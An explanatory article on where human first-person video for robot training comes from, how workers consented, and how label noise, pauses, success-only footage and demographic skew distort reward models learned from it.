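Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning and doing laundry through an app called Index. Figure reports in *Introducing Index* that it has paid out $15 million, that more than 44,000 people contribute each week and that 30 minutes of video arrive every second. At that rate, Index collects as much video as EPIC-KITCHENS contains in under two minutes, and as much as Ego4D contains in about two hours. Figure also reports 264,000 downloads in 108 countries. In October, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, gave newer figures of more than 1.26 million downloads and 37.5 million uploaded clips, according to 易. Figure keeps the data for its own use.

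Other companies collect video to sell. Memories.ai, a start-up in San Francisco, makes a camera weighing less than 45 grams that people can wear on the head, chest or wrist. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports the company's claim that its network recorded more than 1 million hours in the first month of testing, and its aim of more than 10 million by March 2027. In China, the Mifeng platform rents cameras to ordinary people and pays them 20 yuan (about $3) for each hour that passes review, or up to 45 yuan with daily bonuses. 易 tried it for half an hour, wiping tables and doing similar chores, and earned less than 10 yuan for the little over 20 minutes of video that passed review. Renting the camera cost 19 yuan a day at the promotional rate.

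The Chinese retailer JD.com has the largest plan. In April 2026, again according to 易, it announced that it would gather 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each. The settings include warehouses, shops and homes.

Some companies also give video away. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours from Human-1M, a collection ten times that size. The simulation company Lightwheel has released another 100,000 hours, which *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) describes as ranging from cleaning to construction and shop work. Both sources describe the contents of the video but not the terms on which people recorded it.

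### Filmed at work

In October 2026 a reporter visited Texworth, a textile factory in Karur in southern India, where three men were handing out cameras and smart glasses to the workers. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there and earns $90 a month, says in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) that it was the third time someone had told her to wear a camera. She learned from the reporter that the purpose was to train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

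This is one worker's account of one factory, so it can't show how common the practice is. NPR reports that some workers sign up because they are paid hourly for the footage, but that many others appear to have to record themselves without any explanation. Objectways, a company in the same town, sells first-person video to AI developers. Some comes from people who film themselves doing chores in a mock three-bedroom house on its premises, and some from Americans it pays to record their own housework.

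A Chinese sewing worker, whom 易 calls Zhang Li, works in a factory that offered an extra 10 yuan an hour (about $1.40) to anyone who wore a head camera during a normal shift. Soon nearly everyone did. The workers knew about the money but not where the video would go, and many of them didn't much mind. Finding out might be hard, because an order for video can pass through several subcontractors before it reaches a factory. Video from portable cameras sells for roughly 100 to 300 yuan an hour, though part of the difference between that price and the workers' extra pay goes to equipment, processing and rejected footage.

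Egocentric-100K, the large release of factory video mentioned earlier, contains just over 2 million clips, according to Claru's *Egocentric-100K* listing. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) sorts the files by factory and worker number and offers them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The licence covers what users may do with the files and is not evidence of what the workers agreed to.

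| Collection | Year | Size | Where the video came from | What the people agreed to or knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M | 2019 | 134,472 hours | YouTube | No step for asking them |
| Kinetics-700 | 2020 edition | About 648,000 clips | YouTube | No step for asking them |
| HumanNet | 2026 | 1 million hours | Largely the web, plus open datasets and new recordings | No step for asking people in the web video |
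| Charades | 2016 | 9,848 clips | Paid workers at home | Acted out scripts for pay |
| Something-Something V2 | 2017 (first version) | 220,847 clips | Paid workers | Acted out captions for pay |
| EPIC-KITCHENS | 2018 | 55 hours | 32 volunteers | Recorded themselves, alone and unpaid |
| Ego4D | 2021 | 3,670 hours | 931 volunteers | Informed consent, with rights to withdraw and redact |
| Egocentric-100K | 2025 | 100,405 hours | Factory workers | Unclear |
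| EgoSuite-Open100K | 2026 | 100,000 hours | Cleaning, construction, shop work and more | Unclear |
| Human-1M | 2026 | 1 million hours, a tenth of it public | People wearing cameras, with head and hand tracking | Unclear |
| Index | 2026 | 37.5 million clips | Paid app users | Film for pay, for Figure's robots |
| Memories.ai | 2026 | Over 1 million hours | Paid contributors | Film for pay, for buyers the company mostly doesn't name |
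| JD.com | 2026 (plan) | 10 million hours | Warehouses, shops and homes | Unclear |
| Texworth factory | 2026 | Unknown | Factory floor in Karur | One worker says nobody told her the purpose |

### Who agreed, and to what

Agreeing to help with research is different from agreeing to help build a product. Researchers had robots in mind when they made the older collections. Grauman and colleagues chose their activities with robotics and augmented reality in mind, and Damen and colleagues mention robots that learn by imitating people. That doesn't establish what a volunteer in Bristol or Catania expected in 2017. Even a volunteer who expected the footage to be used for research robots may not have expected it to be used for robots that a company sells.

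People who film for Index are in some ways better informed than contributors to Memories.ai, since they deal directly with the company that will use the video. A contributor to Memories.ai can know that the footage will train robots without knowing whose robots they are. Memories.ai says its customers include three of the five leading AI labs, but Shao reports that it declined to name them, citing confidentiality agreements.

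People also differ in how easily they can refuse. Someone who dislikes an app's rates can ignore it, and an Ego4D volunteer could leave the project. Kirubakaran, who has worked at the same factory for ten years, told NPR, "I only know how to do this job." Refusing an employer's request may carry risks that refusing an app does not.

Even when the camera wearer has consented, the footage may show other people who have not. The wearers in Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a 120-hour collection, are trained operators who consented to both the recording and its public release. For people in the background, the company mentions only that software blurred their faces. Shao raises the same concern about coworkers and passers-by in footage from paid contributors.

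A New York start-up called Shift offers free home cleaning in exchange for recording the work with head-mounted cameras, according to the OECD's *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data* (2026). The person who books the cleaning agrees to the recording, but a flatmate whose room appears in the video may not have agreed to it. Shift reportedly anonymises the personal data, but blurring faces would still leave much of the home visible, including any letters and screens in view.

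Some collections let people change their minds later. People who wore Ego4D's cameras could withdraw, and Reka, an AI company that gathers video through its own marketplace, publishes a dataset with a section on consent and takedown. Reka also replaces each contributor's identity with a scrambled code. Kinetics clips are scraped from YouTube, so deleting the original video stops new downloads but leaves existing copies. Deleting a clip from any of these collections doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it.

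## What do wrong labels and pauses do to the reward?

Most rewards learned from video depend on labels, which are either words that someone spoke or wrote about the footage, or each frame's timestamp. Errors in these labels, known as label noise, carry over into the reward. Adding more footage reduces some of these errors but not others.

### Words that miss the picture

RoboCLIP's reward relies on a network trained on HowTo100M, a set of instructional videos scraped from YouTube. Each clip's label is whatever the presenter was saying at the time. In *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022) matched the sentences to the pictures by hand in 80 of these videos, about 10 hours of footage. Only 30% of the sentences described anything visible, and only 15% were spoken while the thing they described was happening. Presenters greeted their viewers, talked about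 how the food tasted, or explained a step well before or after doing it. Speech-recognition software added more mistakes.

Correcting the timing of every mistimed sentence would therefore raise the usable share from 15% to 30% at best, since the other 70% match no moment in the video. Han and colleagues trained two networks to predict the right moment for each sentence and changed the timing only where the two predictions overlapped, which happened for about 30% of sentences. *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (2023) goes further by replacing the speech with short written steps and then timing those. Most of the new steps fit the video, but the method still confused taking toast out of an oven with turning it over.

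The volunteers who filmed EPIC-KITCHENS described their own footage afterward, producing a phrase every 4.9 seconds on average. The phrases tended to lag behind the actions, so Damen and colleagues had four crowd workers mark the start and end of each action and merged the two closest answers if they overlapped by more than half. This corrects the timing but can't recover actions that nobody mentioned. Participants named "open" more often than "close" because their attention had moved on by the time a door was closing. Anyone who searches the labels for clips of closing drawers will therefore miss some. Verghese and Atkeson, who choose their clips by label, also found the start and end times unreliable, so they cut out stretches where the relevant object was out of view.

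Volunteers filmed the Ego4D videos, and separate annotators at two sites in Africa described them. The annotators paused the video whenever the camera wearer did something and wrote a sentence about it, producing 3.85 million sentences in total. Each video has two independent narrations, so comparing them can expose one annotator's mistake. Grauman and colleagues warn that the wording will lean towards local word choices. A second narrator from the same two sites may well share those choices.

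Stock phrases, such as DVD's category "Closing something", lose information even when they are correct. *HD-EPIC* (2025) reports that only 22% of the narrations in Ego4D and 15% in EPIC-KITCHENS are unique sentences. Participants in HD-EPIC, a newer egocentric collection, were instructed to say what they did and, where relevant, how and why. In their narrations, 81% of the sentences are unique, such as "pick plate from a lower shelf using the left hand".

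### A forty-second phone call

Many progress rewards are based on elapsed time rather than words. Robometer's progress label, for instance, is the share of the video that has played. Suppose a woman needs 10 seconds to put a pan away in a drawer. Halfway through, her phone rings, and she talks for 40 seconds before finishing, so the clip lasts 50 seconds. During the call the label rises from 10% (5/50) to 90% (45/50), although the pan hasn't moved.

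The table also shows the target value for a method such as VIP, assuming a reward of −1 for every second before the end and a discount γ of 0.9.

| Moment | Work done | Time label | Value with the call | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | −9.95 | −6.51 |
| Phone rings | 50% | 10% | −9.91 | −4.10 |
| Call ends | 50% | 90% | −4.10 | −4.10 |
| Pan put away | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

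The call accounts for 80% of the labelled progress, and each half of the actual work for 10%. If the scene looks the same throughout the call, a network given one frame at a time can't distinguish the start from the end, so it will tend to predict the average label, about 50%, which is correct because half the work is done. But frames just before the call are still labelled below 10% and those just after it above 90%, so the predicted progress jumps at the midpoint. A network that is also given earlier frames can distinguish the start of the call from the end and learn the wrong labels exactly. A robot might then earn reward for stopping halfway and waiting.

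Earlier frames do help with a similar-looking problem. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand that reaches for a drawer, puts something inside and withdraws. The same picture occurs four steps before the end and again one step before it, so a network that sees only that picture will predict the average, 2.5 steps. Earlier frames can distinguish the two moments because the task has advanced between them. During the phone call the task doesn't advance, and the error is in the label.

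Clips without interruptions have a milder form of the same problem, because clock labels rise at a constant rate even when progress is uneven. Zhang and colleagues point out that progress can jump when a subgoal is finished and can stay flat for a long time during searching, waiting or careful alignment.

### Why the error travels backwards

The value of a frame is a sum over everything that happens after it, so a delay changes the value of every frame before it. In the table, the value is wrong at the start and when the phone rings, and correct once the call is over. The call lowers the early values and also reduces the increase between them. The first five seconds of work raise the value by 2.4 without the call, but by only 0.04 with it. A robot rewarded for increases in value would learn from this clip that the first half of the job earns almost no reward.

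A one-step reward, such as the motion-based one from Verghese and Atkeson, has no such sum. The call affects the examples recorded during it but leaves the correct answers for all other frames unchanged. The learning algorithm still has to add up future rewards, but it does so over the robot's own attempts, which don't include the call. The call does still affect the inputs for other frames, because the network also receives the fraction of the clip that has passed, which the call distorts throughout.

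The comparison with VIP doesn't isolate the effect of pauses, since the two rewards differ in several other ways. In simulation, VIP did about as well as the motion-based reward at opening a cabinet but clearly worse at opening a microwave. Both methods learned from Ego4D's unedited videos of daily life, so pauses in the footage evidently don't always ruin a time-based value.

### Which errors average out

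Suppose a model learns from n labels for the same half-finished state, and each label is off by a random amount of typical size σ plus a fixed amount b. The average label is then off by roughly

b ± σ/√n

With σ at 20 percentage points, the random part falls to 2 points with 100 labels and 0.2 points with 10,000. The fixed part b does not shrink. A crowd worker's mistyped word is mostly random. The missing "close" labels are systematic, because the same lapse of attention recurs in many kitchens. A presenter's habit of announcing each step before doing it is also systematic.

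Phone calls can be either. If every clip had one 40-second call at a random point in the work, the errors in the time label would cancel exactly. When a quarter of the work is done, the call has already happened in a quarter of the clips, where the label is 85%. In the other three quarters, the label is 5%. The average is 25%, which is correct. A call can only add to the remaining time, so the errors in the remaining-time value don't cancel. Before discounting, random calls would stretch the whole scale but leave the states in the right order.

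Pauses that always come at the same point in a task don't cancel out in either case. Nearly everyone who makes tea waits for the kettle between filling it and pouring, so a model trained on a million hours of tea-making would learn that most of the progress happens while the water heats.

Zhang and colleagues warn that occasional human checks can miss systematic errors in automatic labels. Robot training can also turn a systematic error into a behaviour. Luo and colleagues also examined Robometer's test for task success in the experiment where a robot opened the wrong drawer more often. The test gave a positive result for 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of the real successes. Wrong-drawer failures rose along with successes in all five training runs they plot, so repeating the training did not fix the problem.

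### Footage in which nearly everything works

The most serious systematic gap is that recordings rarely show failure. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that the large robot collections consist mostly of successes, so they have few examples near the boundary between acceptable and failed behaviour. Verghese and Atkeson report the same of large collections of human video. People make mistakes in daily life, but they usually recover and finish.

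A model trained only on footage of successful attempts can learn the wrong cue. In the training clips, whenever a person reaches for a microwave and pulls back their hand, the door opens too. A reward could fit all of these clips by tracking the hand, the door or both, and more clips of the same kind wouldn't determine which of these it tracks. The difference matters only when a robot misses the handle, as in the failed attempt that VIP still rewarded.

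Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models on videos of robots that human evaluators had already scored. They measured how often a model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator did, where guessing would give 50%. The models agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time for picking things up and putting them down, and 52% to 62% of the time for using tools. In a separate recording, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave high rewards. When the researchers showed one model videos of real failures before asking for a score, its rankings moved closer to people's. All of the videos were of robots, so the study is only indirect evidence about rewards learned from human footage.

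### Running the film backwards

The cheapest source of bad examples is good footage in reverse. TimeRewarder, the method from Liu and colleagues, takes frames u and v from a clip of T frames, in either order, and trains a network to predict

d = (v − u)/(T − 1)

Moving from the first frame to the last gives 1, and moving from the last to the first gives −1. The robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance between its previous camera image and its current one, plus a bonus for success. A robot that undoes its work should therefore lose reward.

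This design handles the phone call better than a plain clock does. If the picture hardly changes during the call, training includes the same pair of images in both orders, with labels of opposite sign. The best prediction is then close to zero, so waiting would earn almost no reward. But the call still makes the clip five times as long, so each second of work has a label of 0.02 instead of 0.1.

Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten simulated tasks, using 100 videos of a simulated robot for each. It reached nearly perfect success on nine tasks and outperformed the simulator designers' handwritten reward, also on nine. Without the reversed pairs, success dropped sharply on two tasks in which the robot often fails to grasp an object. Human video had a much smaller role. For each of three tasks, the researchers filmed 20 human demonstrations and combined them with a single robot video.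 Success rates were low with either source alone and substantially higher with both.

Reversing a video of a drawer opening only produces a video of a drawer closing. It doesn't show failures such as a gripper slipping off the handle. *ProgressFlip* (2026) reports that models trained on reversed videos systematically overrate unfamiliar situations, and proposes learning from the moments when a human operator steps in to correct a robot.

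### Learning from real mistakes

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use the mistakes that people make while they steer robots. An annotator marks a single moment, the start of the correction. Training then pushes the value of the frames around that moment below the value of frames shortly before and shortly after it, through the loss

L = −w · log σ((V⁺ − V⁻)/c)

V⁻ is the value near the correction, V⁺ is the value before or after it, and c is a constant. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as V⁺ rises above V⁻. The weight w is smaller for frames further from the marked moment, because it is less certain that they belong to the mistake. Frames away from any mistake keep their clock labels.

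On recordings from four tasks with a physical arm, the resulting model valued the frames before a mistake above those at the correction in 74% of cases, compared with 8.6% for Robometer. But Robometer had the best score, 0.994 out of 1, on a standard test of whether predicted progress rises over the course of a clean success. A model can do very well on that test just by tracking how much time has passed. Qin and colleagues then used their model's values to weight each part of a mixed set of demonstrations for imitation. Average success was 80%, compared with 63% for values based only on time and 41% for plain imitation. The study used no human video.

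Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, built a benchmark for such mistakes, with 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. Every recording ends in success, and only 263 contain a mistake. Of the 2,912 expert demonstrations, 84 (about 3%) contain one, which shows how little failure ordinary demonstrations contain. The other 179 recordings with mistakes are among the 244 in which a robot acted by itself until a person intervened.

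Wang and colleagues' labels give each stage of a task a fixed share of the progress. During an error, progress falls, but no faster than it had been rising. For example, if progress has been rising by 1 point per frame and stands at 40%, a 20-frame error can lower it to 20%. This makes the labels depend on elapsed time again, so a slow fumble can lower progress more than a quick drop, even if the drop undoes more work. On the bottle task, the model's average error against these labels was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for an earlier method. The earlier method was slightly better at putting the frames in order. Wang and colleagues tested only the estimates and didn't train a robot with them.

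Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, avoid putting a number on the loss. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, nobody can say what percentage of the task the drop undid, but progress was clearly lower while the cup was down. For a frame with predicted progress p during such a setback, the penalty is

[p − min(p_before, p_after) + m]²

and it is zero whenever the bracket is negative. The margin m is the smallest acceptable gap. With predictions of 0.6 before the drop and 0.65 after the recovery, and m at 0.1, a prediction of 0.7 for the dropped cup costs 0.04, and any prediction below 0.5 costs nothing.

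The method still needs clock labels to set the overall scale of its predictions. A version trained further on comparisons alone satisfied more of the comparisons than any other version, but its predictions barely moved from zero and gave the robot almost no signal. On four simulated tasks, average success over the course of training was 36.7% with both kinds of label and 19.6% with clock labels alone. Replacing the comparisons within an attempt with judgments about which whole attempt was better gave 19.4%. Physical robots that practised for 30 minutes with this method reached 60% success on three insertion tasks and 90% on three simpler ones, compared with 37.8% and 81.7% with Robometer.

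Event2Reward's early training uses about 20,000 hours of material that includes both human video and robot demonstrations. The labels at that stage are based on time, so any phone calls in the human clips count as progress. The marked setbacks all come from robots, and the main experiments don't show what the human videos contributed.

### Failing on purpose

Robot laboratories can also collect failures in large numbers. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) introduces 124,354 robot recordings that include many kinds of failure across 85 tasks. Robots trained with the resulting reward did better on five tasks than robots rewarded only for completing them.

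Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, asked whether people could supply the failures with less work. They adapted Robometer with failures from four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, a robot's own attempts, a simulator, and a person doing the task badly on purpose. The human clips took far less work than the robot recordings because no robot had to be set up or reset. A physical arm then practised three tasks using each version of the reward together with a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best result, but human video was competitive despite the difference between human and robot bodies.

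In the cup-stacking task, the original reward model, trained without the extra failures, put progress at about 50% before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked. Practising with that reward lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

This is the most direct evidence that human video can help with success-only bias, though the clips were very different from everyday footage. Someone staged each failure in the scene the robot would use, and a person graded how much of the task had been done. More clips helped only up to a point. The researchers filmed twenty clips per task, but the human-video reward that the robot practised with came from ten. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* lists among its data sources EgoRecovery, a collection that records how people recover from mistakes, but most of the large egocentric collections have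 no labels that separate a fumble from a success.

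## Whose lives are in the footage, and whose are missing?

People do the same chores in different ways, so a reward learned from correctly labelled video can still suit one home and not another, depending on whose chores the cameras recorded. The best-documented collections of first-person video cover several continents but include few people outside cities and university towns. Video from the web mostly shows what people thought was worth posting.

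### Who wore the cameras

Both VIP and the motion-based reward learned from Ego4D, a collection of video filmed by 931 volunteers who lived in 74 cities in nine countries. Grauman and colleagues report demographic details for only 64% of the volunteers, roughly 600 people, because some sites didn't collect the details and some people declined to answer. Of that group, 45% were female and 96, about one in six, were over 50.

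The research teams recruited volunteers through word of mouth, adverts and community notice boards, mostly in cities and college towns. The COVID-19 pandemic kept many of them at home, so there is plenty of cooking, cleaning and craft work and little footage of large public events. Camera batteries couldn't last all day, and people tended to film the more active parts of the day, so there are probably few quiet hours, when it might be best for a robot to do nothing. The researchers consulted a US government survey of how people spend their time to decide which activities the footage should cover, although the volunteers chose what to do on camera.

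EPIC-KITCHENS is much narrower. Of its 32 volunteers, 15 lived in Bristol, 8 in Toronto, 8 in Catania and 1 in Seattle. They had ten nationalities, and Damen and colleagues call their cooking styles highly diverse, but each person recorded only 1.7 hours on average. They filmed alone, so the videos don't show couples cooking together or a parent cooking with a toddler nearby. Nagarajan and Grauman's scores for which objects belong together come entirely from these kitchens.

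Many of the same researchers later made *Ego-Exo4D*, which combines first-person video with views from cameras on tripods. Its 740 participants, all of whom gave formal consent, filmed in 13 cities in six countries. They were 37% female and 60% male. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2023) explain that they gave priority to experts, such as professional chefs and bike mechanics, because experts are likely to work without mistakes or distractions. The cooks made dishes from a set list that includes omelettes, samosas, sushi rolls and brownies. This produces clean demonstrations, but most homes don't run like a professional kitchen. The participants were also all between 18 and 74, which leaves out people in their eighties, who may have more use for a household robot than most.

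A dataset can have more hours of video without showing more kinds of home. Egocentric-100K has about 27 times as many hours as Ego4D, but all of its footage comes from factory workers.

### What people choose to post

Scraped video covers far more people, but those people decide what to film and post. *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions* (Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues, 2017) describes a gap between reality and the "world of tagged things". Search engines find videos by their titles and tags, and hardly anyone has a reason to tag a video "opening a microwave". People tag unusual events, such as a high jump. When a search for something ordinary does return results, they tend to be atypical. Most pictures tagged "bedroom" are staged, and the bed is almost always made.

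Fouhey and colleagues took a network trained on 1.8 million tagged photos of places and tested it on frames from videos that people had made about their daily lives. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 85% of photos like those it had learned from, but for only 43% of the video frames. It often mistook kitchens for laboratories or ice cream parlours. Accuracy also fell as the camera got closer to things, from 66.5% at distances of 1.2 to 3.7 metres to 28.2% at less than 45 centimetres, where a robot washing dishes would spend most of its time. The researchers blame the tagged photos, which show tidy rooms from a flattering distance.

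The VLOG dataset came from searching YouTube for "daily routine" videos, rather than for particular activities, and extracting the moments when somebody touches something. It has 114,000 clips from 10,700 uploaders, including 296 clips of people using microwaves, although nobody searched for microwaves. *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs* (2019) uses the same approach.

This makes the actions in the footage more ordinary, but not necessarily the people's lives. Fouhey and colleagues accept that such routines are partly aspirational, and that someone who films herself getting up at seven for black coffee may not do it every day. But they argue that pouring coffee looks the same either way. That is a reasonable defence if a model only has to learn how hands move, but a weaker one for a reward, which also depends on how the scenes end. If people clean the kitchen before they film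 it, a model may learn that cooking normally ends with a spotless counter.

Language narrows the sample further. Fouhey and colleagues searched in English and 13 other European languages, so their method would miss most families who title their videos in Hindi or Chinese. HowTo100M has a similar gap because it includes only videos with English subtitles.

A study of software developers gives some idea of how selective people are about what they film. *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (Chattopadhyay, Zimmermann and Ford, 2021) analysed 130 YouTube videos of developers' days. Wellness and lifestyle activities made up 47.3% of the content, and coding and closely related work 11%. The researchers consider the videos a more complete picture of the job than earlier studies gave, and those studies may have left out too much. But developers are unlikely to spend four times as long on wellness as on code,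 so a model that learned what matters in the job from how long each activity appears on screen would get it wrong.

### How a majority becomes a reward

Suppose that in 90% of the clips in some collection, people finish setting the table by laying a plate, knife and fork at each place. Call this setting X. In the other 10%, they finish by putting a stack of plates and the shared dishes in the middle, which is setting Y. A model learns to predict how a clip labelled "set the table" will end, and a robot's reward is the probability that the model gives to the table in front of it. If q is the probability of X, the average loss is

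L = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), which means q = 0.9. A model with q at 0.99 would have a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.33, because it would assign a probability of only 0.01 to the outcome that occurs in the remaining tenth of cases. If nothing in its input shows whose home it is, the trained model therefore scores X at 0.9 and Y at 0.1 in every home, including those where nobody would call X a finished table.

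No label in this example is wrong, since each clip correctly shows what counts as a set table in the home where somebody filmed it. The skew is systematic, so more clips from the same mix of homes would leave the scores at 0.9 and 0.1. (Whether the majority's way has any moral claim on the other homes is a separate question.)

Training then widens the gap, as with the slammed drawer. Always choosing X earns an average reward of 0.9, while choosing Y one time in ten, as people do in the footage, earns 0.82, so a robot that maximises the reward should never choose Y. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy reduces this effect only a little. With β at 0.5 in the formula given earlier, a robot that starts by choosing Y 10% of the time ends up choosing it about 2% of the time.

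Other kinds of reward can treat the minority better or worse. Suppose 90% of people slide a fork to the left and 10% slide it equally far to the right. The average movement is to the left, so a model that predicts the average and rewards only the direction would give 1 for left and 0 for right. VIP is safer for the minority because the user can photograph setting Y as the goal, but VIP's estimate of the remaining distance may be less reliable if few people in the footage use that setting.

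The footage can also be skewed in the materials it shows and the force people use on them. Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, who works for the data company Objectways in Karur, gave NPR the example of plates. Many people in India eat from stainless steel plates, which a robot can grip hard or even drop without damaging them. The same pressure could smash the ceramic plates that many Americans use. Most of Objectways' clients for first-person video of housework are in the United States.

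This skew is unusual because a model trained mostly on steel plates in Indian kitchens would break ceramic plates in Ohio. The problem would also be hard to notice, since a firm grip and a gentle one can look the same on video. A sensible designer would set the grip for the most fragile plate the robot is likely to handle, however rarely it appears in the footage, rather than for the plate found in the most homes. A grip gentle enough for ceramic may occasionally let a steel plate slip, but the fall won't break it, whereas too firm a grip can break a ceramic plate.

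### What researchers have measured

There doesn't seem to be a published audit of whether a robot's reward varies with culture or gender, although a limited search could easily miss one. Researchers have measured similar effects in models that recognise actions and in models that score text and images.

In *What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?*, Plizzari, Perrett and colleagues (2023) cut Ego4D's consented footage into 1.05 million clips of 60 actions, such as cutting, from ten kinds of activity and 13 locations. They tested each method on one activity in one location, such as cooking in Japan, after training it on clips that included no cooking and nothing from Japan. The standard method named the action correctly 21.8% of the time on average and the best method 25.2%, compared with 10.8% for random guessing. One difficulty is that people use different tools for the same action.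 In the footage from Japan, for example, people cut sheets of seaweed with scissors.

Local footage helped in some cases but not in others. Training on other footage from India helped the model recognise shopping in India, but training on footage of shopping elsewhere did not. For arts and crafts in Italy, other Italian footage didn't help, while crafts footage from elsewhere recovered 40% of the accuracy that the model had lost by never training on crafts in Italy. These results come from fairly small networks, and current models would probably do better. The footage may also differ between locations for reasons other than local custom, since the Ego4D teams used seven kinds of camera. But a reward that can't recognise an action in an unfamiliar place is unlikely to score it accurately.

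*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed that a model trained to label activities in web pictures can exaggerate a skew in its training data. In one training set, cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, and the trained model widened that disparity to 68%. This is probably the table-setting problem again, since a model makes fewer errors if it guesses the more common answer whenever a picture is ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues cut the amplification by more than 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy, by keeping the model's overall output close to the proportions in the training set. Models have changed so much since then that the figures are mainly of historical interest.

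Reward models for text and images, which learn from people's ratings, are closer to the robot case because developers use their scores to improve chatbots and image generators, much as a robot trains on its reward. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven text reward models with the answers that 60 demographic groups gave in US opinion surveys. Some models matched people's opinions much better than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education, a skew that few people would have predicted without measuring it.

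The closest measured case of a reward favoring a majority practice comes from image generation. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave image reward models sets of closely matched pictures that differed mainly in a person's apparent race or gender, with a caption naming an occupation. The models tended to score pictures of men higher for occupations in which most US workers are men, and pictures of women higher for occupations in which most are women. Frequency doesn't fully explain the scores, because the models still favored men for a substantial number of mostly female occupations but didn't favor women for mostly male ones.

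Abdel Magid and colleagues also had a computer adjust pictures to raise their scores. They started with pictures of people from different groups and used captions that mentioned neither race nor gender, such as "A photo of a doctor". With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that began as non-White ended up as White, according to software that compared them with photos of people who had reported their own race. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, two other reward models. Most pictures that started as White stayed White. Much the same happens to setting Y when a robot maximises its reward.

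Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced this kind of bias through systems that generate video, using 42 everyday actions, including cooking, cleaning and washing. The human ratings favoured pictures of White people, the reward models trained on those ratings amplified the preference, and the generators trained on the rewards reproduced it in their videos. Changing the mix of people in the rated pictures also shifted the result, so such a skew can be at least partly corrected.

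All of these reward models score text or pictures. The image studies are about how people look, while a household robot's reward mostly concerns what happens to objects. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) is more relevant to robots because it tests language models for bias on tasks that involve robots and people. But it examines models that might direct a robot rather than a reward that might train one.

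### How to test a robot's reward

In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) used a method that researchers could adapt. They rendered videos of a simulated person making the same movement in the same place, with one of seven skin tones. They checked whether models trained on Kinetics, a dataset scraped from YouTube, changed their answers when only the skin tone changed. One model correctly labelled a light-skinned figure as cartwheeling but labelled a dark-skinned figure as performing capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art. All three models in the final test changed some of their answers. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, almost no pair of skin tones caused significantly more changes than the others.

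The test works almost unchanged for robot rewards that, like DVD's, compare the robot's video with a clip of a person doing the task. Researchers would keep the robot's video the same and vary the skin tone or apparent gender of the person in the clip. Any change in the reward would then come from the person's appearance.

To test for household practices, they would vary the result instead. They could film or render a robot setting a table in two groups of homes, one where the residents say that X is finished and one where they say that Y is. In every home the robot produces both settings, with the lighting, the camera and as much of the movement as possible kept the same. For each group g, the measure is

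A_g = the share of homes in which the residents' own setting earns the higher reward

The model from the earlier example would do as follows.

| Homes | Score for X | Score for Y | A_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents use X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Residents use Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0% |

An ordinary accuracy test on the original mix of homes would give this model 90%, which sounds respectable and hides the second row.

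Scores have to be compared within each home, because a difference between the two groups' average scores may not affect what a robot learns. Suppose every attempt in a Y home scores 0.2 lower, perhaps because those kitchens look unlike the ones in the model's training footage. A robot that practises there will still learn the same behaviour, because subtracting 0.2 from every option doesn't change which one is best. Each home also needs clips of half-set tables and dropped plates, to check that the reward can separate good work from bad equally well in both groups.

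With 100 homes in each group, the margin of error on A_g is at most about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one in the table but not a subtle one. Comparing many groups takes much more data, because seven skin tones make 21 pairs and the usual correction for multiple comparisons would lower the threshold for a significant result from 5% to about 0.24%. Finally, the researchers should train a robot with the reward in both kinds of home, since the robot may find behaviour that none of the test clips show.

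### Would footage from more countries fix it?

Filming in more countries would help somewhat. A model trained without examples of setting Y may not recognise it as a set table, and the results for shopping in India suggest that local footage sometimes helps considerably.

But suppose the footage is balanced, with X in half the clips and Y in the other half. By the same arithmetic, each setting scores 0.5, so the robot's choice will depend on something irrelevant, such as which setting is quicker. If it picks at random, it will be wrong in half of all homes. With the skewed footage, it was wrong in only a tenth of them, assuming the homes it serves have the same mix as the footage. Balancing the footage removes the bias against Y, but the robot still doesn't know which setting a particular home uses.

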